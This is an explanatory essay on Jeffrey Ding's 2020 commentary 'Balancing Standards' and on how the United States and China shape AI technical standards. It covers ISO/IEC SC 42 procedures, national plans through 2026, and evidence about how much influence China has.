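# Jeffrey Ding's "Balancing Standards" on US and Chinese AI Standard-Setting

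## What is "Balancing Standards," and why do AI standards matter?

"Balancing Standards: U.S. and Chinese Strategies for Developing Technical Standards in AI" is a short commentary by Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of international relations. The National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), a research institute in Seattle, published it on July 1, 2020. It is about the priorities that governments balance when they promote technical standards for artificial intelligence and data. Technical standards are documented specifications and procedures that companies follow when they build and test products.

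Ding was then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. In an interview that September, *Jeffrey Ding on Examining AI Development Between the United States and China*, Patterson (2020) introduced him as the China lead of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford research group. GovAI counted nine core researchers that year. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019), a GovAI affiliate, had already presented international standards as a means of global coordination on AI, and Ding had commented on the draft. Ding also published ChinAI, a newsletter of English translations of Chinese writing on AI. Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules for AI* (2019) covered a Chinese white paper on AI standards and credited him with the translation.

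Ding summarized the commentary in an issue of ChinAI, which Finadium's *China Standards 2035 are the "real key" to Sino-US tech competition* quotes. He wrote that "there's more to technical standards-setting than zero-sum competition between great powers," and that he had analyzed how China, the United States and other countries were balancing their priorities in standardizing data governance and AI. He cited the commentary again in April 2021, in a footnote to a passage on the growing habit of discussing standards as a contest between the two powers. He wrote there that the purpose of international standards is global agreement on technology that works for everyone. The text of the commentary was not available, so this account of Ding's reasoning relies instead on DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), which he wrote with Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks,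 and his April 2021 essay in the roundtable *Navigating China's Growing Digital Influence* by de La Bruyère, Kania and colleagues (2021).

### What a technical standard does

A USB-C cable from one company can charge another company's phone because both companies followed the same published standard, which specifies the shape of the plug, the position of its contacts and the signals that pass through them. Engineers call this interoperability, and AI developers now want it for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. *China Moves to Standardize AI Agents* (Ma, 2026) describes China's first national standards of this kind, which cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, exchange messages and use tools. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists seven Chinese documents on connecting agents.

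Other AI standards deal with measurement. Suppose two vendors each advertise a facial recognition system as 99 percent accurate. One tested it on passport photographs and counted the strangers whom the system wrongly matched. The other used frames from street cameras and counted the people whom the system failed to recognize. A buyer cannot compare the two figures unless both vendors follow a standard test procedure that uses the same kind of images and counts the same errors. In the 2018 DigiChina article, Ding and his co-authors wrote that agreed tests for facial recognition and service robots could prevent high-profile accidents and build public trust. Other standards cover how an organization runs itself. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews the results at intervals.

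Most standards are voluntary, but governments can make them mandatory. An industry group released the USB-C specification in 2014, and Apple kept selling iPhones with its own Lightning port for another nine years. Since December 28, 2024, however, the European Union has required new phones sold there to have a USB-C port if they charge by cable.

A law can also rely on a standard without making it compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the European standards officially listed for the purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company can comply in other ways, but it must then prove that it has done so. White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reported from a 2026 summit on AI standards that organizations may be concentrating on technical standards while laws such as the AI Act are still developing. According to the DigiChina article,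 domestic Chinese standards work much like regulation, since auditors can check companies against them even where they have no formal legal force. Among lawyers, Mueller and Yoo (2025) are fairly optimistic about standards as a responsive way to govern AI, though they don't call them a cure-all.

A de facto standard emerges through wide use and doesn't need a committee's approval or a legal mandate. Adobe's PDF format spread because people found it useful, and ISO made it a formal international standard only in 2008, fifteen years after its release. Formal standards can also go unused. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, point out that industry ignores standards it finds useless, so a government that pushes a poor specification through a committee may gain very little.

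### How an international standard comes about

The main international forum for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in October 2017. It met in Beijing the following April. ISO and IEC are non-governmental organizations whose members are national bodies. ANSI represents the United States in ISO, and the Standardization Administration of China represents China. ANSI also holds SC 42's secretariat, which means it administers the subcommittee's work. In 2018, Ding and his co-authors observed that there was no consensus on which aspects of AI needed standards.

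A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. The committee's participating members vote on whether to take it up, and enough of them must also agree to provide experts. These experts, who come from companies, universities and government laboratories, form a working group and write the drafts, settling most points by consensus. National bodies then send comments, sometimes hundreds on a single draft, which the drafters must address.

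ISO and IEC then circulate the draft to all their national bodies for the decisive ballot, which lasts twelve weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and objections without technical reasons do not count. If forty participating members vote and nobody else does, eleven reasoned objections stop the draft. ISO and IEC hold a final ballot if the text has changed in substance, and then publish the standard. The whole process usually takes about three years.

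Each country has one vote in these ballots, so neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard alone. A country can have more influence earlier in the process, through the proposals it makes, the experts it sends and the committees its people chair.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies can join, pay dues and contribute drafts, but only member governments take part in formal votes on standards. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, says ITU standards carry particular weight in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia because many governments there lack the resources to write their own.

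Industry bodies work differently. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership and avoids votes. Anyone may join the discussion, and the chair of a working group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus." In 3GPP, companies draft the specifications for mobile networks and vote on them, and they do not always side with other companies from their own country. Ding's 2021 essay recalls that Lenovo, a Chinese firm, backed a 5G technology led by the American company Qualcomm when an alternative from Huawei was available. Lenovo's founder faced a public backlash in China when the vote came to light in 2018.

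Who takes part seems to affect how well rivals cooperate. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on AI standards in transnational bodies, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organizations. Membership is one of three factors in her explanation. It can hardly account for the whole difference, since the experts and governments were also negotiating about different things, and a test method is easier to agree on than an ethical principle.

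### Why governments took an interest

By 2021, the geopolitics of technical standards was getting so much attention that Ding thought it disingenuous to keep saying people overlooked standards. Some of that attention is about money. When a committee writes a patented invention into a standard, everyone who implements the standard needs a license. The owner of such a "standard-essential patent" can collect royalties on rivals' products as well as sell its own. Standards bodies commonly ask patent owners to promise "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which limit royalties but don't set a specific rate.

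Chinese companies first encountered this system by paying royalties. Encode gives the example of those that Chinese manufacturers paid on DVD players. China's payments for American intellectual property, only part of which were for essential patents, rose from $755 million in 1999 to $8.3 billion in 2017, according to Ding's 2021 essay. By then the position in telecommunications had changed. Ding cites a Japanese research firm's 2020 count that ranked Huawei third in the world for essential 5G patents, behind Samsung and Qualcomm. A popular Chinese saying ranks companies that make standards first, those that make technology second, and those that only make products last.

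The 5G story may not carry over well to AI. A mobile network standard is full of inventions that every phone has to use. Much of SC 42's work is on documents like glossaries, test procedures and methods for managing risk, which contain few such inventions. Rules for how AI agents communicate could turn out to be more like 5G.

Standards can also affect companies' access to markets, even when no patents are involved. World Trade Organization rules oblige governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary standard can become a condition of sale in many countries at once. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, connected AI standards to market access and complained that Europe's foreign policy makers were absent from the places where experts wrote them. Zero-sum accounts of standards leave out the possibility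 that several countries gain access together. For example, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, argued in 2020 that closer alignment between Chinese and international standards would cut engineering costs for foreign firms entering China and make exporting easier for Chinese firms.

National security brought in a different set of officials. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, says the wider policy community came to engage with technology mainly through security. A commentary in Lawfare bases its security argument on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese military hacking campaign that US agencies described in 2023. The hackers reached pipelines, water plants and power grids through outdated routers and other unsecured entry points. The campaign is a good argument for having security standards and applying them, but it is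 not evidence that Chinese participation in standards bodies is dangerous. The two concerns are often raised together.

Security policy can also hinder standards work. After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure what they could lawfully discuss in meetings that Huawei attended, and some stopped developing 5G protocols with it. In his 2021 essay, Ding treats this as a case of US firms putting themselves at a disadvantage. The Commerce Department issued a rule permitting such exchanges in June 2020, about two weeks before NBR published his commentary.

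Standards can also carry political values through their definitions. Axios noted in 2019 that the meaning of "fairness" in AI was still unsettled. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves 60 and 40, which is fair if fairness means equal error rates for both groups, but unfair if it means equal approval rates. To approve 50 from each, the bank would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. A committee that writes either definition into a standard is choosing one view of fairness over the other.

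Values can also enter through a system's design. In his 2021 essay, Ding reports that researchers warned about Chinese firms' efforts to merge the internet's data link layer, which carries data between neighboring machines, with its network layer, which routes data across the wider internet. They feared this would give network operators more control and allow finer-grained surveillance. In AI, the usual example is facial recognition standards at the ITU. Leaked documents obtained by the Financial Times in 2019 pointed to Chinese influence on those standards.

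Encode, which is worried about such cases, quotes an assessment that only a tiny share of the technical standards developed in China reflects authoritarian values. According to the same assessment, those few could have large effects if they became international standards, because people normally take a standard for granted once products and services follow it.

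## How do China and the United States set AI standards?

Companies supply much of the expertise behind AI standards in both China and the United States. The governments differ more in how much they plan the work. When NBR published "Balancing Standards" in July 2020, Chinese agencies had spent three years planning which AI standards they wanted. The US government had one plan, from August 2019, for how federal agencies should contribute to standards that private bodies develop.

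### China's plans before the commentary

In July 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. In a 2018 DigiChina article, Ding, Triolo and Sacks counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan and 26 of the word for "policy." A word count is weak evidence of priorities, but the plan also set a 2020 deadline for having China's first AI technology standards in place.

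The white paper that Ding translated came out in January 2018. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, coordinated the drafting. Of the 30 organizations listed as contributors, 21 were companies, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The list had no major civil society groups, although groups like the Partnership on AI and the AI Now Institute were leading similar discussions in the United States.

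The drafters arranged AI standards in five layers: foundations, supporting platforms, key technologies, products and services, and applications. For a payment terminal that recognizes faces, the layers might cover, in order, the definition of "biometric data", chips, image recognition, the terminal itself, and its use in shops. A safety and ethics category applied to all five layers. An appendix listed 200 standards that existed, were in development or had been proposed, and the drafters marked 23 standards as urgent. Only 20 of the 200 were then going through ISO and IEC, 19 of them in biometrics.

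The drafters acknowledged that China's existing definition of consent didn't go far enough to protect privacy, because AI can infer things about people that they never agreed to disclose. For example, a shop's model might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The drafters wanted new rules for such inferences, while the government was wary of rules so strict that they would hold back the industry.

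Ding and his co-authors saw several motives for China's work on AI standards. Common formats would let organizations pool data and connect their systems, and patents in international standards could bring in royalties. The government was interested in standard safety tests partly because it worried about social stability. Another motive was prestige, specifically the ability to shape international rules, which Chinese officials call the "right to speak," or discourse power.

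That last motive came partly from regret about the internet. American researchers designed its core protocols in the 1970s, and China had no full connection until 1994. By the time Chinese companies and officials had a large stake in the network, others had settled its basic rules. The DigiChina article presents the push on AI standards as an effort to avoid repeating that experience, now that China has a large market and leading technology companies.

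China had an early opportunity in April 2018, when SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing. Countries had competed hard for the committee's secretariat, which went to ANSI. Ding and his co-authors described holding the meeting in Beijing and choosing Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, to chair the committee as a consolation of sorts. A large Chinese delegation presented the white paper. The committee set up a working group on foundational standards and three study groups, and a CESI official became convener of the study group on computational approaches. Chinese delegates' proposals included work on how to represent and compress neural networks. The joint committee above SC 42 also wanted it to cover social questions such as algorithmic bias, on which Ding and his co-authors expected serious disagreement.

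China Standards 2035 covered much more than AI. The Standardization Administration of China announced in 2018 that it was preparing this long-term strategy. The annual work plan it published in March 2020 ranged from epidemic control and agriculture to blockchain, 5G and AI. According to the Chinese article that Finadium reposted in translation, foreign observers read the plan as a preview of the 2035 strategy, which foreign media were calling an upgrade of the industrial policy "Made in China 2025." Its author expected the blueprint by the end of 2020. People were therefore debating the strategy before its release when Ding's commentary appeared in July 2020.

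### The American model and the 2019 plan

Private organizations run most standard-setting in the United States. The forerunner of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) dates from 1918, but the government never gave the organization an official charter or the power to coordinate the country's many standards developers. In the 1970s, critics complained that large companies were using the system to lock out competitors. The Federal Trade Commission investigated and concluded in 1978 that the government should regulate the process. ANSI and other private bodies strongly opposed regulation.

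In 1982 the White House budget office issued the final version of Circular A-119, which directs US federal agencies to use private-sector standards unless these are impractical or conflict with the law. Congress wrote a similar preference into the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. *The Silent Struggle*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, cites that act as part of the basis for the country's industry-led approach. American technology companies also formed standards consortia in the 1980s because they found the older international standards bodies slow and formal.

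The US government still influences AI standards as a customer and as a source of measurements. NIST, for example, runs public tests of facial recognition. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same images and publishes the error rates. The results give the industry a common measure of accuracy, which NIST doesn't require anyone to use. Chinese companies have also entered the tests, and one of them, Yitu, advertised its high ranking in 2018.

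According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), President Trump's executive order of February 2019 called for technical standards that would make AI less vulnerable to attack and reflect federal priorities for innovation and public trust. It also called for international standards to promote those priorities, and it assigned NIST to plan the government's part. NIST took comments on the plan from industry groups like The App Association, which represents small software companies.

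The final plan, published that August, named nine areas for AI standards, including terminology, data, performance testing, risk management and trustworthiness. NIST recommended better coordination among agencies, more research on how to measure trustworthiness, partnerships with industry and strategic engagement abroad. It also said an agency could monitor a standard, participate in the work, influence it or lead it. For example, the Defense Department might lead on a standard that its weapons depend on but only monitor one for shopping software. Unlike the Chinese white paper, the plan did not list individual standards for the country to produce.

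### Priorities that conflict

Both governments have a problem with timing. A committee that standardizes a technology early may lock in a poor design, but if it waits, companies may build incompatible products and then resist changing them. In his essay for the 2021 roundtable by de La Bruyère and colleagues, Ding used a phrase from the economist Paul David, who called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a technology's direction at the start, when they know the least about it. China runs more risk of locking in a poor design because its agencies plan early and in detail. An American agency that leaves the choice to the market runs more risk of ending up with several incompatible designs.

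Standards that favor a country's own companies can also reduce compatibility. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of a few Chinese companies to get the encryption technology. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, the US government protested, and Beijing postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004. Such rules can protect domestic companies, but they also leave those companies with products designed for one market. *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, says that foreign firms have to adjust their products to Chinese standards even when they already follow international ones.

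The two countries' approaches to safety and innovation are harder to compare because they started from different assumptions. In 2018 Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that existing laws and regulators covered AI well. The Chinese white paper's drafters assumed that AI needed new standards and worried about making them too strict. One of their four ethical principles is meant to balance a company's duty to be transparent about its AI with its right to keep trade secrets.

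Later events in China suggest that this conflict may be milder than American companies feared. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This doesn't prove that the rules helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation necessarily cripples an AI industry.

### China after the commentary

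China published its first detailed guidelines for a national system of AI standards about a month after Ding's commentary. Five agencies, including the cyberspace regulator and the ministries for science and industry, issued the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). The agencies aimed to set up an initial system by 2023, giving priority to urgently needed standards on data, algorithms, systems and services.

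China's national standards strategy followed in October 2021 and was less alarming than early coverage of China Standards 2035 had suggested. It set targets of adopting at least 85 percent of international standards by 2025 and of cutting the average time to write a national standard to under 18 months. Another goal was for government and the market to contribute equally to the supply of standards. Carnegie Endowment (2021) described this as a nudge toward a greater role for industry within a system that remained much more state-centric than those of the United States and Europe. The change had begun in 2014 with reforms that allowed organizations outside the government to issue "association standards," which resemble the voluntary standards common in the West.

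In 2024 the Chinese government turned to large language models and the use of AI in factories. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set goals for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying them, and participation in more than 20 international standards. In December 2024 the ministry announced a 41-member committee for AI standards, with members from universities, research institutes, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

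At the plenary of China's information technology standards committee in May 2026, the head of the Standardization Administration and a vice minister of industry stressed the need to update AI and cloud computing standards faster. More than 2,000 experts attended the plenary and the accompanying Standards Week, according to the *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. By August, the industry ministry was reporting nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to People's Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), though that figure doesn't measure how many of them companies use.

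The standards for AI agents, released in June 2026, are the clearest case of early action. Zhao's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, presents the seven documents as one connected system. Suppose a factory's AI agent needs to buy steel. It looks for suppliers' agents that have published descriptions of what they sell, checks one agent's identity, exchanges messages with it about price, and calls a payment tool to place the order. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace which agent did what.

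Companies could reuse standard components for each step, which should reduce development costs, according to the state broadcaster's account in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Ma thinks Beijing wants to define this infrastructure before large-scale purchasing begins. Setting standards this early could give China considerable influence over the design of agents, but it also exposes the country to the "blind giant" problem, since agents are changing quickly and nobody has much experience running millions of them together.

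### The United States after the commentary

The US government has intervened more in standard-setting since 2020, though it still relies on industry. The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 aimed to invest in the research behind standards, broaden participation, train more people in standards work, and protect the integrity of the international system. The last objective was aimed largely at China, because the administration accused the Chinese government of pushing top-down approaches to dominate future markets. The strategy kept the private sector in the lead but gave federal agencies a larger role in areas where companies see too little profit to do the work themselves.

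NIST published a plan for global engagement on AI standards in July 2024. To address the timing problem, its staff separated topics that were ready for standards, such as terminology and risk management, from those that needed more scientific work first. A committee cannot write a reliable test for a property that researchers don't yet know how to measure.

The second Trump administration changed the emphasis of US policy on AI standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The following month, in its AI Action Plan, the White House called on officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also intervened in the content of NIST's voluntary framework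 for managing AI risks, telling the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

In slides that SESEC (2025) published, Chinese officials at CESI summarized the new US administration's policy as deregulation and AI sovereignty. But they judged that American industry's standards work was still focused on safety and governance, including transparency, bias and data privacy. Companies have their own reasons to care about these subjects, since customers are reluctant to buy systems they don't trust.

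### Is China state-led and America market-led?

The United States Studies Centre contrasts a decentralized, industry-led American approach with a well-resourced, state-led Chinese one. This is a reasonable description of who plans the standards, but a less accurate one of who writes them. In *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Junhua Zhu describes the Chinese approach as state-guided but enterprise-led. The membership of the 2024 committee and the 2018 list of contributors both fit this description.

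The state has much more power over standards in China than in the United States, even when engineers from similar companies write the text. Chinese ministries choose the subjects, a ministry institute often coordinates the drafting, and the Standardization Administration approves national standards. American companies usually choose their own subjects, and if they dislike the result, they can take their work to another body or publish it on their own.

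Standards for AI agents show how the two countries compare. In the United States, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with a protocol that lets agents communicate with one another. Both companies later handed their protocols to the nonprofit Linux Foundation. NIST's center started its own agent standards initiative only in February 2026, and planned to support industry-led standards and openly developed protocols. China's national standards cover much of the same ground but add a unified identity system. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all begun supporting Anthropic's protocol in 2025, more than a year before the national standards came out.

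Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may spread standards without any standards committee. A May 2026 War on the Rocks article warns that the rapid adoption of cheap Chinese models risks entrenching Chinese standards. Developers write software around a model's formats, so switching models later can mean rewriting that software. The White House made a similar argument for American models in its 2025 plan, saying that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

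The country that makes a popular model doesn't necessarily set the standards for using it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its programming interface to be compatible with OpenAI's, so that customers could switch to DeepSeek with few changes to their code. A Brazilian company that switches uses a Chinese model through an American format, and can switch back just as easily. The market share of Chinese models is therefore a poor measure of how far Chinese standards have spread.

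## How much influence does China have in international standards bodies?

In April 2021, nine months after "Balancing Standards" came out, Ding concluded in his essay for the roundtable by de La Bruyère and colleagues that China's influence over standards had clearly grown but that people often overstated it. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure influence. It is easy to count proposals and committee posts but much harder to find out whose ideas ended up in a standard.

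### Proposals and posts

According to Ding's essay, Chinese submissions to ISO and IEC had been growing by 20 percent a year, and the number of ISO and IEC secretariats China held had risen by about 70 percent in a decade. At the ITU, Chinese organizations submitted 830 documents on wired communications in 2019, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. In 2018 the IEC elected its first Chinese president, Yinbiao Shu.

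Ding accepted these figures but thought the submission counts were a poor guide to influence. Many Chinese provinces and cities pay companies for each proposal they submit, and some participants split one proposal into several to improve the national statistics. For example, a company with a single method for testing speech recognition could submit separate proposals for noise, accents, speed, vocabulary and microphones. This would add five to the count, and the company might collect five subsidies.

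Committees also reject a high proportion of Chinese proposals as low-quality before the later stages of drafting. A country that submits 100 proposals and gets 10 accepted has probably had less effect than one that submits 20 and gets 15 accepted. However, Sheehan and Feldgoise report that large numbers of weak proposals slow down committees and have led some American companies to withdraw from the ITU's standards work, which leaves Chinese companies with fewer rivals there.

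Committee posts are better evidence of influence, because the people who hold them organize the work. But ISO's rules require chairs to set aside their national position, and Ding found no systematic evidence that working groups with Chinese leaders were more willing to adopt Chinese proposals. Some chairs try to keep politics out of the work, but others may show favoritism. Settling the question would require comparing how Chinese proposals of similar quality fare in groups with and without Chinese leaders.

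China also started from a low base. Ding cited data from Japan's standards committee showing that China's share of chairs and vice-chairs on ISO and IEC technical committees had grown a lot but was still smaller than the shares of the United States and Germany.

For AI, Ding relied on a 2020 master's thesis by Francis Devlin at Peking University. Devlin found "moderate levels" of Chinese representation in the ISO and IEC groups working on AI, and concluded that the US, EU and Australian governments had exaggerated China's influence on AI standards. This is useful evidence, but the AI committee, SC 42, was still very young. In December 2020, ISO listed only six published SC 42 standards and 22 in development. Devlin could observe who attended and who held posts, but had little finished work to examine for Chinese influence.

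### Later counts across all subjects

Two American think tanks soon reached conclusions close to Ding's. For the Atlantic Council report *Standardizing the Future*, Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021) collected membership data on 39 standards bodies and interviewed experts. They found that the United States held at least half of the votes in 11 of the bodies, and that China's representation was far from disproportionate, especially given the size of its economy. Companies or individuals must hold the votes in those 11 bodies, since no country can have half the votes in ISO. The finding is therefore strong evidence of American influence in industry bodies but very weak evidence about SC 42.

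Counting people by nationality can also misstate the Chinese government's influence. Law enforcement experts told Neaher and colleagues that businesses with no visible link to the government might be acting on its behalf, in which case the count would understate its influence. The count would overstate it if engineers from Chinese companies were only pursuing their employers' interests.

In the 2023 Carnegie article, Sheehan and Feldgoise found that China participated in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when it ranked third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. China held 69 ISO secretariats in 2021, fewer than Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Japan, and slightly fewer than it held in 2016. The growth in secretariats that Ding described had therefore stalled in ISO by the time he wrote about it.

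China has since moved into first place in participation. In July 2025, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, said that about 99 percent of the organization's technical committees included Chinese experts and that China provided leadership in around 10 percent, according to China Daily. The participation figure can hardly rise further, so it is no longer a useful measure of China's progress. A committee also counts toward the 99 percent even if its only Chinese expert attends occasionally.

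The number of leadership positions China holds has started growing again, at least by its own figures. SESEC (2026) reports official totals for the five-year plan that ended in 2025: 26 new secretariats, 30 more committee chairs and 486 more conveners, who lead working groups. These totals cover every subject, including solar panels and robots for elderly care. The figure for new secretariats also doesn't account for any that China gave up.

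The official count of standards is harder to interpret. The same summary gives the number of international standards led by China as 1,079 in one place and 532 in another, without explaining the difference. Even a consistent total would not show what "leading" involved, since a Chinese project leader may have written most of a document or spent three years incorporating other countries' objections.

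### China's place in the AI committee

In November 2024, Americans held the top positions in SC 42, chair and committee manager (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The conveners of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The Chinese convener led the group on computational approaches.

China appears to have gained the leadership of a second group since then. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), Chinese experts were convening the data group by December 2025. That group's work includes standards for the quality of the data that developers use to train and test AI.

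It can be difficult to assign a committee post to a country. Wael Diab, the chair of SC 42, worked for Huawei when the committee first met in 2018, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists him under the United States because ANSI is his national body. A researcher would therefore have credited the committee's most senior post in 2018 to China if counting by employer, or to the United States if counting by national body. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

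China has also been registering more experts with SC 42. SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) puts the total at 106, after 23 were recruited in 2024. These experts can influence early drafts, but they don't give China more votes. Without comparable figures for other countries, the total doesn't show whether China's delegation is unusually large.

The share of standards projects that China leads is a more direct measure of its influence. SESEC's December 2025 report names 11 projects under Chinese leadership. Comparing them with ISO's lists of SC 42's published and ongoing work shows that Chinese experts led 7 of the committee's 43 published documents, or about 16 percent, and 4 of the 49 in development, or about 8 percent. The second share could be higher if China has started new projects since SESEC's report. This is a substantial contribution for a committee with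 dozens of member countries, but it is far from control.

China's influence depends on the subjects of the standards it leads as much as on their number. The seven published Chinese-led documents include a method for assessing how well a model classifies things, a framework for managing data quality, and a specification on keeping automated systems controllable. Two others are overviews of computing methods and devices. The list of Chinese-led projects does not include the committee's standard on AI terminology or its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

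Leading a project is also only one way to shape a standard. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. British experts edited four, a Chinese expert edited one, and no American edited any. The absence of American editors does not mean that the United States had no influence on AI standards that year.

A government could use leadership of an international project to export its own rules, but in one unfinished Chinese-led project, guidance on the risks of generative AI, much of the borrowing has gone from the international document to a proposed Chinese national standard. The national standard's main drafters, who work for Alibaba Cloud and also contribute to the international document, based it on that document's framework. According to SESEC, they told colleagues that the international specifications would need substantial changes to work in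 China. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first.

So China may lead the writing of an international standard and then follow a different one at home. This weakens the assumption that a Chinese-led ISO standard simply copies a Chinese rule, though the drafters could still favor tests that suit Chinese products.

In a report on a newer Chinese AI committee, SESEC judged that China's experts had built "substantial influence" within SC 42. That sounds stronger than the "moderate levels" Devlin described five years earlier, but China has gained posts and published standards since then. Both descriptions fit a committee in which China is one of several important participants.

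### Do Chinese companies vote together?

Large numbers of Chinese participants would matter more if they acted as a bloc, but they don't always. In Ding's best-known counterexample, Lenovo backed a Qualcomm-led error-correcting code over Huawei's for carrying 5G data. Such codes let a phone reconstruct data that arrives damaged. In a separate vote, Lenovo backed Huawei's code for control signals. It seems to have decided each vote on the merits or on its own commercial interests.

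This case shows that Chinese companies don't always vote by nationality, but one company's vote can't show how often they vote differently. Ding supported the broader point with a 2004 study by Xiangkui Yao and Richard Suttmeier, who found that Chinese firms sometimes backed foreign technology leaders over standards promoted by their own government. Both examples predate the worst of the conflict over Huawei. The public anger at Lenovo's founder in 2018 also gave other Chinese executives a reason to be more careful.

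In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants in two telecommunications standards meetings were told they had to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call this a blatant violation of the norms and rules of standards bodies, but they believe such incidents are rare. They read comments to NIST about Chinese participation from 15 American private-sector organizations, mostly industry associations. Only one organization described a case of undue influence, and two others said that the concern existed.

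Fifteen comments are a small sample, and some organizations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. But American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise much the same thing as the comments in private, when they had less reason to be cautious. They described some Chinese proposals as good and well resourced, and others as weak and quickly dismissed.

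The danger of bloc voting also depends on the body. Twenty Chinese companies that agree on a position can each vote for it in 3GPP, where companies vote, but China has only one vote in an SC 42 ballot however many of its companies agree. To coordinate in SC 42, the companies would have to work through the drafting groups, where experts can outlast or outnumber those who disagree. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that reports of Chinese bloc voting tended to come from bodies with government members, such as the ITU.

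### The case for greater concern

In her essay for the 2021 roundtable, Emily de La Bruyère, a co-founder of the consulting firm Horizon Advisory, argues that Beijing wants to define the systems on which the digital economy will run, including networks, payments and logistics platforms. This is a much larger concern than committee seats, because whoever builds a system that others depend on gets a lasting advantage. The United States, for example, can borrow more cheaply because of the dollar's role in the world economy. If Chinese payment systems became dominant worldwide, China might get a comparable financial benefit and could also monitor international transactions and gain leverage over them.

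She adds that China has long sought access to foreign markets while keeping its own relatively protected. Other countries could come to depend on Chinese systems without China depending equally on theirs. If she is right, the counts of posts and proposals leave out most of the problem, because a country can lock in its technology by building infrastructure before any committee votes on a standard.

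Her evidence comes mainly from Xi Jinping's speeches, official documents and Chinese academic commentary. These are good evidence that Chinese leaders have large ambitions, but much weaker evidence that the plan is working, since officials and scholars have reasons to describe the country's prospects in grand terms.

One example of ambition on that scale is New IP, an internet proposal that Chinese engineers presented at a United Nations telecommunications forum in 2019. Today's internet protocols mostly just move data between addresses and leave most other functions to the software at each end. Oxford Information Labs, a British research company, warned that New IP would replace these open and lightweight standards with an architecture "built for surveillance." According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *If the U.S. Doesn’t Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (2025), the system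 would have attached a person's identity to every website visit and click.

Western governments fiercely opposed New IP, a Chinese proposal to change the internet's basic protocols, and China shelved it. The critics were right to take it seriously, since the change would have affected everyone who uses the internet. But its failure is also evidence against the idea that China can get what it wants from standards bodies. Large proposals attract attention, and governments have time to organize against them.

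A narrower standard may meet much less resistance, so the ITU's work on facial recognition is in some ways more worrying. According to Encode, documents leaked to the Financial Times in 2019 indicated that these standards were shaped by a Chinese effort to increase data-sharing and supply surveillance technology to African countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. A standard specifying which facial data a camera system should store could make it easier for police to combine databases, even if nobody discussed politics when setting it.

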